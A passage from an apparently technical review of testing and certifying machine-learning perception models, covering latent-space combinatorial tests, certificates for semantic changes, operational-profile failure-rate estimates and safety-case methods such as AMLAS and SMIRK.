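3. It picks a point from each combination on the list and turns it into an image.
4. To make rare images, it uses only points that lie unusually near to or far from the centre of the latent space.

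The generator for handwritten digits uses nine numbers, and the range of each is divided into 20 intervals, which gives 20⁹, or 512 billion, combinations. There are at most 672,000 combinations of intervals for three numbers at a time, and 14,658 images were enough to cover the feasible ones in the typical region of the space.

These images have no labels, so Dola and colleagues run two networks trained on the same data and count a fault when the networks disagree. For TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing task, the networks disagree if their predicted headings have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range. This oracle misses any mistake that both networks make, and it counts a disagreement about an unrecognisable image as a fault.

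The table compares the region that contains 99% of the generator's output with a rare region that contains about 0.01%. The percentages in the table are the reported faults divided by the number of tests.

| Images | Faults in typical region | Faults in rare region |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet | 12.9% | 17.0% |
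| Simulated driving | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Dola and colleagues conclude that faults become denser as inputs become rarer, but this holds for only four of the five collections, the exception being the driving images. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticises CIT4DNN for targeting rare inputs instead of the model's weaknesses, and the driving result supports this criticism.

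CIT4DNN reaches rare combinations efficiently. For TaxiNet's rare region, it covered every feasible combination of three intervals with 15,446 images in about a minute, while random sampling tried 1.7 billion points in an hour and covered 85% of the combinations. Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with random sampling on coverage but not on the number of faults found, for which they compared it with another generator, Sinvad. We therefore can't tell whether covering every combination finds more faults than the same number of random images would.

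Full coverage is also limited to what the generator can produce, and the generator may reproduce the real images badly. Dola and colleagues found a similar generated image for 89.7% of the real test images for TaxiNet, but for only 27.4% of the real driving images. As with RBT4DNN's generators, a condition absent from the training images is unlikely to appear in the output. CIT4DNN could therefore reach 100% coverage of a Martian collection that has no dust storms without generating one. The tester would have trouble noticing this gap, because the numbers in the latent space are not labelled with names such as "dust".

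### Covering arrangements of traffic

*Scene graphs*, the graphs of objects and relations that RBT4DNN uses to label driving images, are easier to interpret. *S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) uses these graphs to sort images into classes, so that a developer can see which traffic arrangements a collection lacks. In a study of camera-based driving in simulation, S3C separated the classes of input that caused failures better than existing techniques did.

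This makes a missing class a useful warning, but coverage depends on what the graph records. If it records only the positions and types of objects, a white car and a green car in the same place belong to the same class, so a collection could cover every class without containing any green cars.

Other measures focus on the vehicle's movement. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines sensor readings with a calculation of where the vehicle could physically go next, and counts the different situations that result. In a study of two vehicles in two simulators, this measure correlated strongly with the number of crashes found. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) also reports a strong correlation between its measures of test quality and the number of bugs found in simulated driving.

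Adding tests to a suite can never reduce its coverage or the number of crashes it has found, so a correlation between the two is most convincing when the suites compared are the same size.

### A weakness with several possible causes

Coverage shows which conditions the tests included, and the next step is to check how well the model did in each. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes how researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, did this. They modified the CARLA simulator to record a description of every scene along with the image and its labels. They trained a segmentation model on the images and calculated its score separately for different values of each scene feature.

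They also moved a pedestrian around a scene and mapped the model's score at each position. As expected, the model recognised nearby pedestrians better than distant ones. But the map was not symmetrical, so something other than distance also affected the score.

It is difficult to find out which feature causes a model to fail because features often occur together. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pedestrians in dark clothes, 800 of them far away, and 1,000 in light clothes, 200 of them far away. The model detects 95% of nearby pedestrians and 60% of distant ones, whatever they are wearing. It will then detect 67% of those in dark clothes and 88% of those in light clothes. A developer who looked only at clothing would see a gap of 21 percentage points and might collect more pictures of people in dark clothes, which would not solve the problem.

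Comparing pedestrians at the same distance would reveal the real cause of the weakness, if someone had recorded the distance. The Lamarr Institute gives an example of a weakness caused by location, contrast and occlusion together, and leaves a method for ranking features by importance to future work. In a simulator, the tester can change one feature at a time, but this will not reveal a weakness that appears only when several features change together.

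### Predicting combined changes from pairs

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of simple tests to predict how a model will perform on untested combinations of image changes. The tester chooses several changes, such as blur and brightness, and gives each one a severity from 0 (no change) to 5. The score for each combination of severities is the share of test images that the model still gets right.

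Three changes with six settings each, including "off", give 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the image unchanged, 15 apply a single change, 75 apply two and 125 apply all three. TestifAI tests the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predicts the results for the 125 with all three.

If the changes acted independently, the tester could try multiplying their scores. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would predict 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for the combination. The earlier calculation for lighting and traffic light poles in SEFAR used a similar rule. The rule is flawed here because each score also counts the images that the model gets wrong without any change. If a model had 80% accuracy and none of the three changes affected it, it would score 0.8 on every test, but the rule would predict 0.51 for the combination.

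Independence between pairs of changes does not guarantee independence among three changes either. Arif and colleagues consider independence among three likely in realistic cases, but a model might recognize a traffic sign that is dark and blurred, or blurred and small, and fail when the sign is all three.

For their main experiments they instead train a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the severities. A forest can only average outcomes in its training data, so it can never predict a score below the lowest one there, even though three severe changes together may well be worse than any pair.

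Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks, including German traffic signs and object detection in driving images. They report an error of less than 7% for scores averaged over groups of settings. However, the error reached 10.9 percentage points for the group in which all three changes had a severity of at least 3. TestifAI had not run any of the settings in that group. A predicted score of 70% there could therefore mean a true score of 59% or 81%. This group matters most to anyone concerned about fog, darkness and a dirty lens occurring together.

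More than 90% of the errors for single settings were within 0.1, but that figure includes the 91 settings used for training. If all the larger errors were among the 125 predictions, up to about one in six predictions was off by more than 0.1.

Skipping the settings with three changes reduced the number of times the model had to run by 58%. Also stopping each test as soon as its result settled raised the reduction to as much as 83%. With four changes, TestifAI needs to run 171 of 1,296 settings. Arif and colleagues found that running some of the three-change settings as well improved the predictions, and they recommend doing so when a tester suspects that several changes interact.

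Severe combinations can also make an image unrecognisable, so a low score may not indicate a weakness in the model. TestifAI can predict a measure of image quality the same way it predicts scores, and the tester can exclude settings where the predicted quality is too low. The measure is imperfect. Arif and colleagues show an identifiable image and an unidentifiable one with the same quality score. They describe their results as an empirical summary, not a certificate.

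### Proving a result for a whole range

Certification starts by expressing a change as a number. For brightness, this could be the amount *b* added to every colour value in an image. The proof then concerns the *margin*, which is the score of the predicted label minus the highest score among the other labels. As long as the margin is positive, the label stays the same.

Suppose the margin is 0.06 on the original image and falls by 0.02 for each unit of *b*:

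*m*(*b*) = 0.06 − 0.02*b*

The margin is positive for every *b* below 3, so one calculation covers all these values, including those such as 1.37 that may never have been tested. The calculation covers only this image, so a picture of another street needs its own certificate.

Real networks are not linear, so most verifiers calculate an upper and a lower limit for the numbers in each layer. These limits are often too wide. Suppose one part of the network reduces the margin by 0.05*b* and another increases it by 0.03*b*. The total is the same as before, and the true margin is at least 0.02 for *b* between 0 and 2. A verifier that treats the two parts separately must combine the largest loss (0.10) with the smallest gain (0). It gets a lower limit of 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04 and cannot certify the range, although the model never fails in it.

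Splitting the range into four equal parts solves this. In the last part, where *b* is between 1.5 and 2, the lower limit is 0.06 − 0.10 + 0.045 = 0.005, and in the others it is higher. But splitting takes more computation, and large networks may need very many parts. Unlike a failed test, a failed proof therefore doesn't show that the network makes an error.

Rotation is harder to verify than brightness because every pixel moves, but it still has an exact formula. The score Berghoff and colleagues measured for rotation was an upper limit on the true score, which is the share of signs recognised at every angle in the range. A certificate gives a lower limit. If a network recognises 97% of the signs at every tested angle and a verifier certifies 80% of the signs for the whole range, the true score lies between 80% and 97%.

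### Variations without a formula

No simple formula turns a dry street into a snowy one. Researchers have therefore used learned generators to define such changes, as Hanspal and Lomuscio did in work presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. In the simplest case, a generator *G* draws a street from a list of numbers *z*, and moving in a direction *v* adds snow:

image = *G*(*z* + *tv*), with *t* between 0 and 1

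A verifier can treat the generator and the perception model as one large network whose only input is *t*. If the verifier proves that the label never changes, the proof covers every image the generator produces along this line, but not kinds of snow that the generator has not learned to produce.

In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (June 2026), Yang, Montague and colleagues object that such generators need substantial training data for each variation, which is a serious obstacle for something like a dust storm on Mars. Their method defines the variation in words.

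It applies to CLIP, a model that converts both images and phrases into lists of numbers. We can picture each list as an arrow of length 1. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the label whose arrow points in the most similar direction. The method uses these arrows as follows:

1. The tester writes two phrases that differ only in the feature of interest, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their arrows define a plane.
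2. Software splits the image's arrow into a part that lies in this plane and a remainder.
3. It rotates the part in the plane towards the second phrase and leaves the remainder unchanged.
4. It calculates the angles at which the predicted label changes.

At angle *φ*, the margin between two labels is

*m*(*φ*) = *A* cos *φ* + *B* sin *φ* + *C*

where *A*, *B* and *C* are fixed numbers that depend on the image, the phrases and the labels. Solving *m*(*φ*) = 0 gives the exact points of change, so the method avoids the overcautious limits described above. In one example, the label remains "gyoza" for the first 77% of the range and then becomes "samosa".

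The calculation is exact, but no image of a triangular dumpling is involved. It assumes that rotating the arrow has the same effect as changing the shape of the food. To allow for errors in this assumption, Yang and colleagues add a *misalignment budget*, *δ*, which is how far the arrow of a real image may lie from the calculated one. The certificate then requires

*m*(*φ*) > *δ* × (distance between the two labels' arrows)

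In the linear example, if the labels' arrows are 0.5 apart and *δ* is 0.04, the margin has to stay above 0.02, which reduces the certified range from 3 units to 2. With *δ* = 0.12, the certified range falls to zero.

The user chooses *δ*. Yang and colleagues did not measure the real misalignment, which they say would take additional annotation. They formally assume that *δ* is at least the distance between any matching image and phrase. This assumption is demanding, because the margin can never exceed the distance between the labels' arrows, so no certificate is possible once *δ* reaches 1. A distance of 1 corresponds to a similarity of 0.5, and CLIP's similarity between a photograph and a suitable caption is often nearer 0.3, which puts them more than 1 apart. Taken literally, the assumption could rule out most certificates. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits can become conservative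 when images and phrases are poorly aligned.

### How well the words matched the pictures

Yang and colleagues sampled arrows within the budget and found that the label almost always stayed the same where they had certified it. The algebra already implies this result, so the sampling checks the calculation but not the assumption about real images.

A more informative experiment used sequences of photographs in which a feature gradually changed. For each sequence, the team calculated the share of the range over which the label stayed the same and compared it with the share in the certificate. They did the same for ExactLine, an older method that blends two images into each other. The table gives some of the average differences in percentage points, so lower is better.

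| Photographs | Feature | Change defined by text | Blending two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Colour | 11.3 | 32.8 |
| Cars | Viewpoint | 8.2 | 31.7 |
| Cars | Background | 3.0 | 21.4 |
| Aircraft | Viewpoint | 26.8 | 31.9 |
| Aircraft | Background | 14.9 | 13.0 |

The text-defined changes were closer to the photographs in most comparisons, though not for aircraft backgrounds. But an average difference of 26.8 points is still large. For example, a label might be certified to hold across 90% of a change in viewpoint when the estimate from the photographs is 63%.

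The photographs are not an entirely independent standard, because the researchers used the vision-language model itself to help order them. Some comparisons in the study show no difference, but Yang and colleagues caution that this can happen when the label never changes in the photographs. Such cases provide little evidence about whether the method finds the right point of change.

These certificates also do not show that a label is correct, just as a metamorphic test for an unchanged label does not. The method needs a model that compares images with phrases, which a robot's network does not do if it directly outputs acceleration. Yang and colleagues intend their results to complement tests designed for a particular application, and warn against reading them as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical deployment.

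### When the list or the formula is incomplete

Any claim about coverage depends on a complete list of features. Suppose the tester with ten features has covered all 720 pairs but forgotten raindrops on the lens. The calculated coverage is 100% despite the omission. Adding raindrops as an eleventh feature with four values creates 160 new pairs and reduces the coverage to 82%. The number of possible combinations rises to about 4.2 million. TestifAI also depends on a complete list, and on the assumption that testing pairs of changes reveals most of what happens when three or more combine.

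A certificate depends on an accurate mathematical model of the change. The haze formula described earlier assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere, so a proof for every density from 0 to 0.03 would not cover a bank of fog that begins 20 metres ahead, even if its density is 0.02.

If the model fails on a photograph of that fog bank, the proof is still correct, but it covered a different set of images. Developers can check for this by photographing the same scene in clear air and in real fog. If the clear photograph has a certificate and the model's label changes in fog of a certified density, the formula omits something that affects the model's output.

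## From test failures to a probability of failure in use

Neither coverage nor a certificate shows how often a model will fail in use. Estimating that requires weighting the failure rate under each condition by how often the condition occurs, as with the blue cars earlier. A test set built to explore unusual conditions gives them far more weight than they have in operation.

Suppose a rover's perception model meets three conditions:

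| Condition | Share of images in use | Failure rate | Share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Dusk | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Dust | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

A tester who makes equal numbers of images for each condition will measure an average failure rate of (0.1 + 1 + 20)/3, or 7.0%. In operation the model fails on 0.38% of images, the sum of the last column. If the rover moves to a site where 5% of images show dust and 86% show clear weather, the same model will fail on 1.18%.

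Dust causes more than half of the failures in use, so the estimated overall failure rate is very sensitive to dust's share. If the 20% came from 20 failures in 100 independent tests, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 29%, which puts the overall rate between 0.31% and 0.47%. Mistaking a 5% share of dust for 1% would cause a larger error, understating the overall rate by a factor of three. This tester would probably learn more from weather records than from another thousand pictures of dust.

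The balanced test set is still useful, because a representative sample of 300 images would contain only about three with dust, far too few to measure the failure rate in those conditions. The mistake is to average the results without weighting them. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that tests of chosen scenarios can support a reliability estimate if the tester knows the probability of each group of scenarios and of the scenarios within it. An operational design domain lists the conditions but not these probabilities. Without them, the remaining risk is unknown even if the tests cover every group.

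The same weights determine which repairs are worth making. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Even fixing many of these faults makes little difference to users. In the rover example, halving the failures in dust lowers the overall rate from 0.38% to 0.28%, while halving those at dusk lowers it only to about 0.34%.

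### Dividing the input space into cells

Three conditions fit in a small table. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same weighting to all the inputs a classifier might receive. They build on a method that Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, demonstrated on simplified cases. The aim is to estimate *λ*, the probability that the model misclassifies the next input. They divide the input space into *m* small cells and calculate

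*λ* = Op₁*λ*₁ + Op₂*λ*₂ + … + Opₘ*λ*ₘ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and *λ*ᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell.

Their main example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which the model classifies points in a square. Each point has only two coordinates, so every step is easy to follow:

1. They measure the smallest distance between two points with different labels and make the cells slightly smaller than that, so that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. This gives 250 × 250 cells.
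2. They estimate the probability of each cell with *kernel density estimation*, which places a small smooth hump over every data point and adds up the humps. Cells near many data points get a high probability.
3. They draw random points in each cell and count the share that the model misclassifies. A labelled data point in the cell supplies the correct answer. If a cell contains points with different labels, they cautiously set *λ*ᵢ to 1.
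4. They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products.

Both estimates are uncertain. If they are all independent, the variance *V* of the total is

*V*(*λ*) = Σ [*λ*ᵢ² *V*(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ² *V*(*λ*ᵢ) + *V*(*λ*ᵢ) *V*(Opᵢ)]

and the upper limit with 97.5% confidence is *λ* + 1.96 √*V*(*λ*).

For the Siemens points, Dong and colleagues estimate *λ* at 0.4891%, with an upper limit of 0.4899%. That limit looks far too close to the estimate. They report a variance of 0.000004, which by their own formula gives a limit of about 0.88%. The formula produces the printed limit only if the square root is left out, or if the column labelled variance actually contains standard deviations.

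### What the cells assume

Dong and colleagues state and discuss seven assumptions. One is that the available data follow the operational profile, which they admit may not hold because developers often collect equal amounts of training data for each class. Two others are that all inputs within a cell are equally likely and that the estimates for different cells are independent.

The treatment of cells with no labelled data is the most worrying. The model's own majority prediction over random points in the cell is taken as the correct label. If the model is wrong throughout the cell, its wrong label is therefore treated as correct and the cell counts as perfect. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model performs really badly in some regions, and suggest that people might label such cells.

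Their results suggest that the problem is real. They tested three sets of artificial points:

| Data | Error on held-out points | Estimated *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Siemens example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the held-out points follow the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates *λ*, so the two columns should roughly agree. They differ tenfold for the sparse data, and the gap narrows as denser data leave fewer cells empty. We would expect this pattern if the vote hides errors. Dong and colleagues instead take the low estimates as a sign that the models are robust. Chance may also account for part of the difference between the columns.

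### An underwater vehicle and a ground robot

Dividing up images this way is impossible. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each into just two halves would already produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore compress each picture with a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that CIT4DNN uses to generate tests, and estimate the operational profile from the compressed versions. They then rebuild the pictures and test small pixel changes around a random selection of them. The estimate becomes a weighted average:

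*λ* = Σ *w*ᵢ*λ*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the estimated probability of the region around picture *i*. The uncertainty they report comes only from the choice of pictures. They assume that errors in the weights and in each *λ*ᵢ are negligible by comparison.

The weights may count the operational profile twice. If the images already follow the profile, common conditions appear more often in the selection, and the weighting increases their influence again. For example, 1,000 images from the rover might consist of 900 in clear conditions, 90 at dusk and ten in dust, with the three conditions taking up equal amounts of the compressed space. A plain average would then be the right method, and it gives an estimated failure rate of 0.38%. Weighting each image by 0.90, 0.09 or 0.01 instead reduces the influence of dust from 1% to about 0.01%, and the estimated failure rate to 0.11%.

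Dong and colleagues tried the method on two robots. The first is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The second is a physical Jackal, a wheeled ground robot that must recognise five traffic signs. For each robot, they trained one detector normally and another *adversarially*, on images with small pixel changes computed to mislead it. They plot their estimates of *λ* for the robots and give the detectors' average precision as numbers.

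| Robot | Precision, normal training | Precision, adversarial training | Their conclusion about reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle (simulated) | 0.917 | 0.854 | Adversarial training improved it |
| Ground robot (physical) | 0.988 | 0.801 | Adversarial training may harm it |

The ground robot's precision on one-way signs fell from 0.990 to 0.520. Training against pixel changes had reduced ordinary accuracy so much that it could make the robot less reliable overall.

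For CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, adversarial training lowered *λ* from 31.5% to 9.7%, although the error on unaltered held-out pictures rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. Which detector is better in use depends on how often a camera produces pixel changes of this kind, but the method assumes that all changes within the allowed range are equally likely.

In a more direct check on a medical tool with only 11 inputs, the method's estimate agreed with one based on 100,000 random samples. This supports the calculation for a small number of inputs but provides little evidence about how well it works for camera images.

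Small pixel changes also don't cover conditions such as dusk or dust. Dong and colleagues suggest that the distribution within a cell could ideally reflect natural variations such as lighting. As the method stands, a dust storm affects *λ* only if the original images include one. Testers who work with semantic variations can apply the formula more directly by treating each named condition as a cell, as in the rover example.

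The failure rate also depends on what counts as an "input". At ten images a second, a failure rate of 0.38% per image is about 137 failures an hour, though most may be harmless after accounting for the robot's movement and tracking. Dong and colleagues count only the image in which an object first appears. This gives one result per object and makes it more plausible to treat the results as independent.

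### How many tests must a model pass?

Testers can avoid cells altogether by drawing tests at random from the operational profile. If a model fails each test with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs enough tests that a model with *p* = 0.0001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Solving 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, so the model must pass 29,956 tests without a failure.

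| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

If the tester plans to allow one failure, the 29,956 tests become about 47,400.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, "95% confidence" here describes how unlikely such a clean record would be if the failure rate were too high. It does not mean that the model has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the tests.

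### What ten edits of one picture are worth

An image editor could produce 29,956 pictures in a few days, but edits of the same seed are not independent tests. SEFAR's 1,000 tests per feature, for example, came from 100 seeds, each edited ten times.

Statisticians use a standard formula for samples that come in groups like this. If each seed has *k* edits and the results for edits of the same seed have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* tests are worth roughly

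*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 1,000 edits are worth 1,000/5.5, or about 182. With *ρ* = 0 they would be worth the full 1,000, and with *ρ* = 1, where a seed's edits all pass or all fail, only 100.

Making more edits of the same seeds adds little evidence. If results from the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, 100 seeds provide at most as much evidence as 200 independent tests, however many edits the tester makes. With ten edits per seed, the tester would need about 16,500 seeds to match 29,956 independent tests.

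The 0.5 is an assumption, and a tester with results for each seed could calculate the true value. In SEFAR's results, the failure rate for green vehicles was 39.7%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the tests are independent and 7 if they are equivalent to only 182 independent tests. Even with the wider margin, the rate for green would be clearly higher than the 11.3% for blue. The Mars model passed all 1,000 tests in strong winds, which would rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% if the tests were independent and above about 1.6% if they were equivalent to 182. Both limits apply only to seeds and edits like those in the test.

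Real driving produces dependent results as well. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how a system's inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while. A car may make a long series of mistakes in a fog bank, and a long record without mistakes can come from driving only in mild conditions. Their related paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), concludes that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic".

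Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify after a series of successes, allowing for doubt about whether the tests were independent. This confidence rose with each success at first but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run of successes is also what an assessor would expect if successes tend to follow one another, in which case the run proves little. More of the same testing cannot then remove the doubt, so the assessor needs separate evidence that the tests are independent.

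### When the profile is uncertain

All of these calculations need an operational profile, and developers often don't have one. A new robot has no record of use, and an old record becomes unreliable when the robot moves to a new place or the weather changes. Language models have the same problem. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Nobody had measured the real mix of the two tasks, and changing the assumed mix substantially changed the model's estimated reliability.

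A tester can at least carry this uncertainty through to the result. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does so for groups of language-model agents with an *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which gives each condition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. If a log of *M* inputs contains *c* examples of a condition, its share lies between

*c* / (*M* + *s*) and (*c* + *s*) / (*M* + *s*)

where *s* sets how cautious the range is. Suppose the rover's log has 100 independent entries, of which 90 are clear, nine at dusk and one in dust. With *s* = 2, the share of dust lies between 1.0% and 2.9%, and the overall failure rate between 0.37% and 0.76%. With 10,000 entries in the same proportions, the range almost disappears. But it allows only for a short log, and a long log from last year's site could still be wrong about this year's. The approach also remains to be tested on perception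 models.

Estimating the profile takes less work than estimating failure rates because nobody has to label the objects in every image. A visibility meter or weather station can record how often the rover works in dust. Dong and colleagues also suggest updating the profile during operation and using software that detects sudden changes in it.

Defining the conditions is harder. "Dust" can mean anything from a faint haze to a storm, and the failure rate depends on the mix of thin and thick dust. If the 20% comes from tests in thick dust, but nine in ten dusty images show thin dust in which the model fails 2% of the time, the true rate in dust is 3.8%. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer examples in each, and somebody has to choose the boundaries between them.

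Generated images add a further difficulty, because what a typical dust storm looks like in them depends on the generator. A tester can correct the share of each condition with weights, but correcting the mixture within a condition, such as thin and thick dust, requires real images or at least measurements of how thick the dust usually is. Even then, the generated images may differ from what a camera would record. If the model's real failure rate in dust were 40% instead of the 20% measured on generated images, the rover's overall rate would be 0.58% instead of 0.38%. Zhao and colleagues report that rigorous methods for translating a simulation's realism into a measurable risk are still lacking, and they offer a formal comparison of synthetic and real results as a first step.

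### Starting from earlier evidence

Nearly 30,000 failure-free tests is a demanding requirement, but assessors rarely start with no knowledge at all. Bayesian methods let them combine the test results with what they already had reason to believe, called the *prior*. However, a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify one. When testing produces few or no failures, the estimated failure rate may depend heavily on details of the prior that the assessors made up.

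*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from the assessor, who might say only "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", as in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

In the simplest case, the assessor has a confidence of *θ* that the failure probability is no higher than a target *ε*, and needs to show that it is no higher than a less strict limit *b*. The most pessimistic prior places all the confidence exactly at *ε* and all the doubt just above *b*. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the confidence that the model meets the limit is at least

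*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

If the limit on the probability of failure is 1 in 10,000 and the target is 1 in 100,000, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the system meets the target needs about 8,300 failure-free tests to reach 95% confidence that it meets the limit. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 32,700, and one who starts with 95% needs none. The method is therefore only as sound as the reasons for the starting confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that this approach could make the necessary testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

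Salako and Muhammad list independent tests, robustness analyses and experience with comparable systems among the possible reasons for initial confidence. Semantic tests can therefore contribute even when they do not follow the operational profile. If a determined search finds no failures in dust, fog and glare, the model deserves more initial confidence than an untested one. But no formula converts semantic test results into "90% confidence", and an assessor who made that judgement would have to defend it.

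### Evidence from the field

Testing in real operation automatically follows the operational profile but exposes people to an unproven system. Salako and Muhammad describe staged deployment as a way to limit this risk, in which the operator starts with a few vehicles and adds more as failure-free operation accumulates.

Even in the field, somebody has to decide whether each output was correct. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation, and the answer depends on the simulation.

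They should also record the type of every failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor fails for the first time after about 900 billion correct classifications. An assessor who takes into account whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm may need about 10 trillion more correct classifications to regain the earlier confidence. An assessor who records only "one failure" would calculate about a thousandth of that number. With weaker prior evidence, no number of correct classifications is enough. If a good monitor might never miss a danger, a single miss strongly suggests that this is not a good monitor. The example uses illustrative and extremely strict targets, but it shows that leaving out detail can make an apparently cautious calculation too optimistic.

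Software updates are a more common obstacle. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires all the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If a fleet recorded 1,000 independent encounters a month, it would need two and a half years to record 29,956, and a team that retrained its model every three months would never collect that many on one version. Salako and Muhammad point to methods that carry evidence over from an earlier version. Some of these methods assume that the change was an improvement, which retraining does not guarantee. The Mars terrain model's best scores fell after retraining.

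## How the evidence enters a safety case

Even a carefully estimated failure rate does not show that a robot is safe enough to use. Somebody has to argue from the number to that conclusion, and the safety case sets out the argument. For the campus rover, it might consist of four claims, each supported by the next:

1. The rover is acceptably safe for delivering parcels on campus paths in daylight and light rain.
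2. Its perception model meets the safety requirements that engineers derived from the rover's hazards.
3. The model meets them throughout the operational design domain, including in its rarer conditions.
4. Test results show this.

Semantic robustness results belong to claim 4 and support claim 3. Failures are stronger evidence than passes. If the model detects every bench in 1,000 pictures of wet paths, claim 3 becomes more plausible, but one valid failure on a wet path refutes the claim as stated. The engineers must then repair the model, exclude rain from the domain or restate the claim as a rate, such as "misses at most 1% of benches on wet paths".

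The steps between the claims also need support. To get from claim 4 to claim 3, the engineers must show that the tests represent the domain and that the images resemble what the rover's camera would record. To get from claim 2 to claim 1, they must show that they found all the important hazards, that the requirements control them, and that the planner and brakes also work. Tests of the perception model provide almost no evidence for the step from claim 2 to claim 1.

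### Robustness in the six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method for assuring machine learning covers claims 2 to 4. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the argument.

| Stage | What the engineers do | Where robustness comes in |
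|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the robot's safety requirements the learned component must meet | The description of the environment determines which variations matter |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for the model | Robustness requirements, such as detecting people in any pose |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect images for training and testing | Examples of each condition, such as street lighting |
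| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | Failures during development, which may call for more data |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model independently of its developers | Semantic tests, and proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test the whole system | Closed-loop tests and monitoring during use |

Stage 2 must always include robustness requirements. One example is that the component "shall perform as required in the defined range of lighting conditions". This requirement can be tested only after someone has defined the range and written a separate performance requirement.

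Most semantic tests belong in stage 5, where each requirement needs at least one test or proof. The evidence must cover the relevant variations and their combinations, and be meaningful to a safety engineer. Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving a network is robust to pixel changes below 0.06 gives little information about how it performs in rain.

The developers must not see the verification images. Failures they have used for retraining therefore count as stage 4 development evidence. A team that uses a search like SEFAR's needs to run it twice, once for the developers and once, with different seed images, for the independent testers.

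AMLAS does not supply two important parts of the argument. It assumes that the robot's safety requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole robot must establish. Its argument for stage 5 also includes a claim that the test environment is sufficiently representative of the real platform, but the guidance does not develop this claim. Evidence about the validity of generated images belongs under this claim, and engineers must work out how to provide it.

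### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages to SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians, and published the complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a *runtime monitor*, software that checks a system while it operates, accepts or rejects the detection. The monitor works like the out-of-distribution detectors described earlier, but examines only the part of the image around the object. If the monitor accepts the detection, the car brakes as hard as it can.

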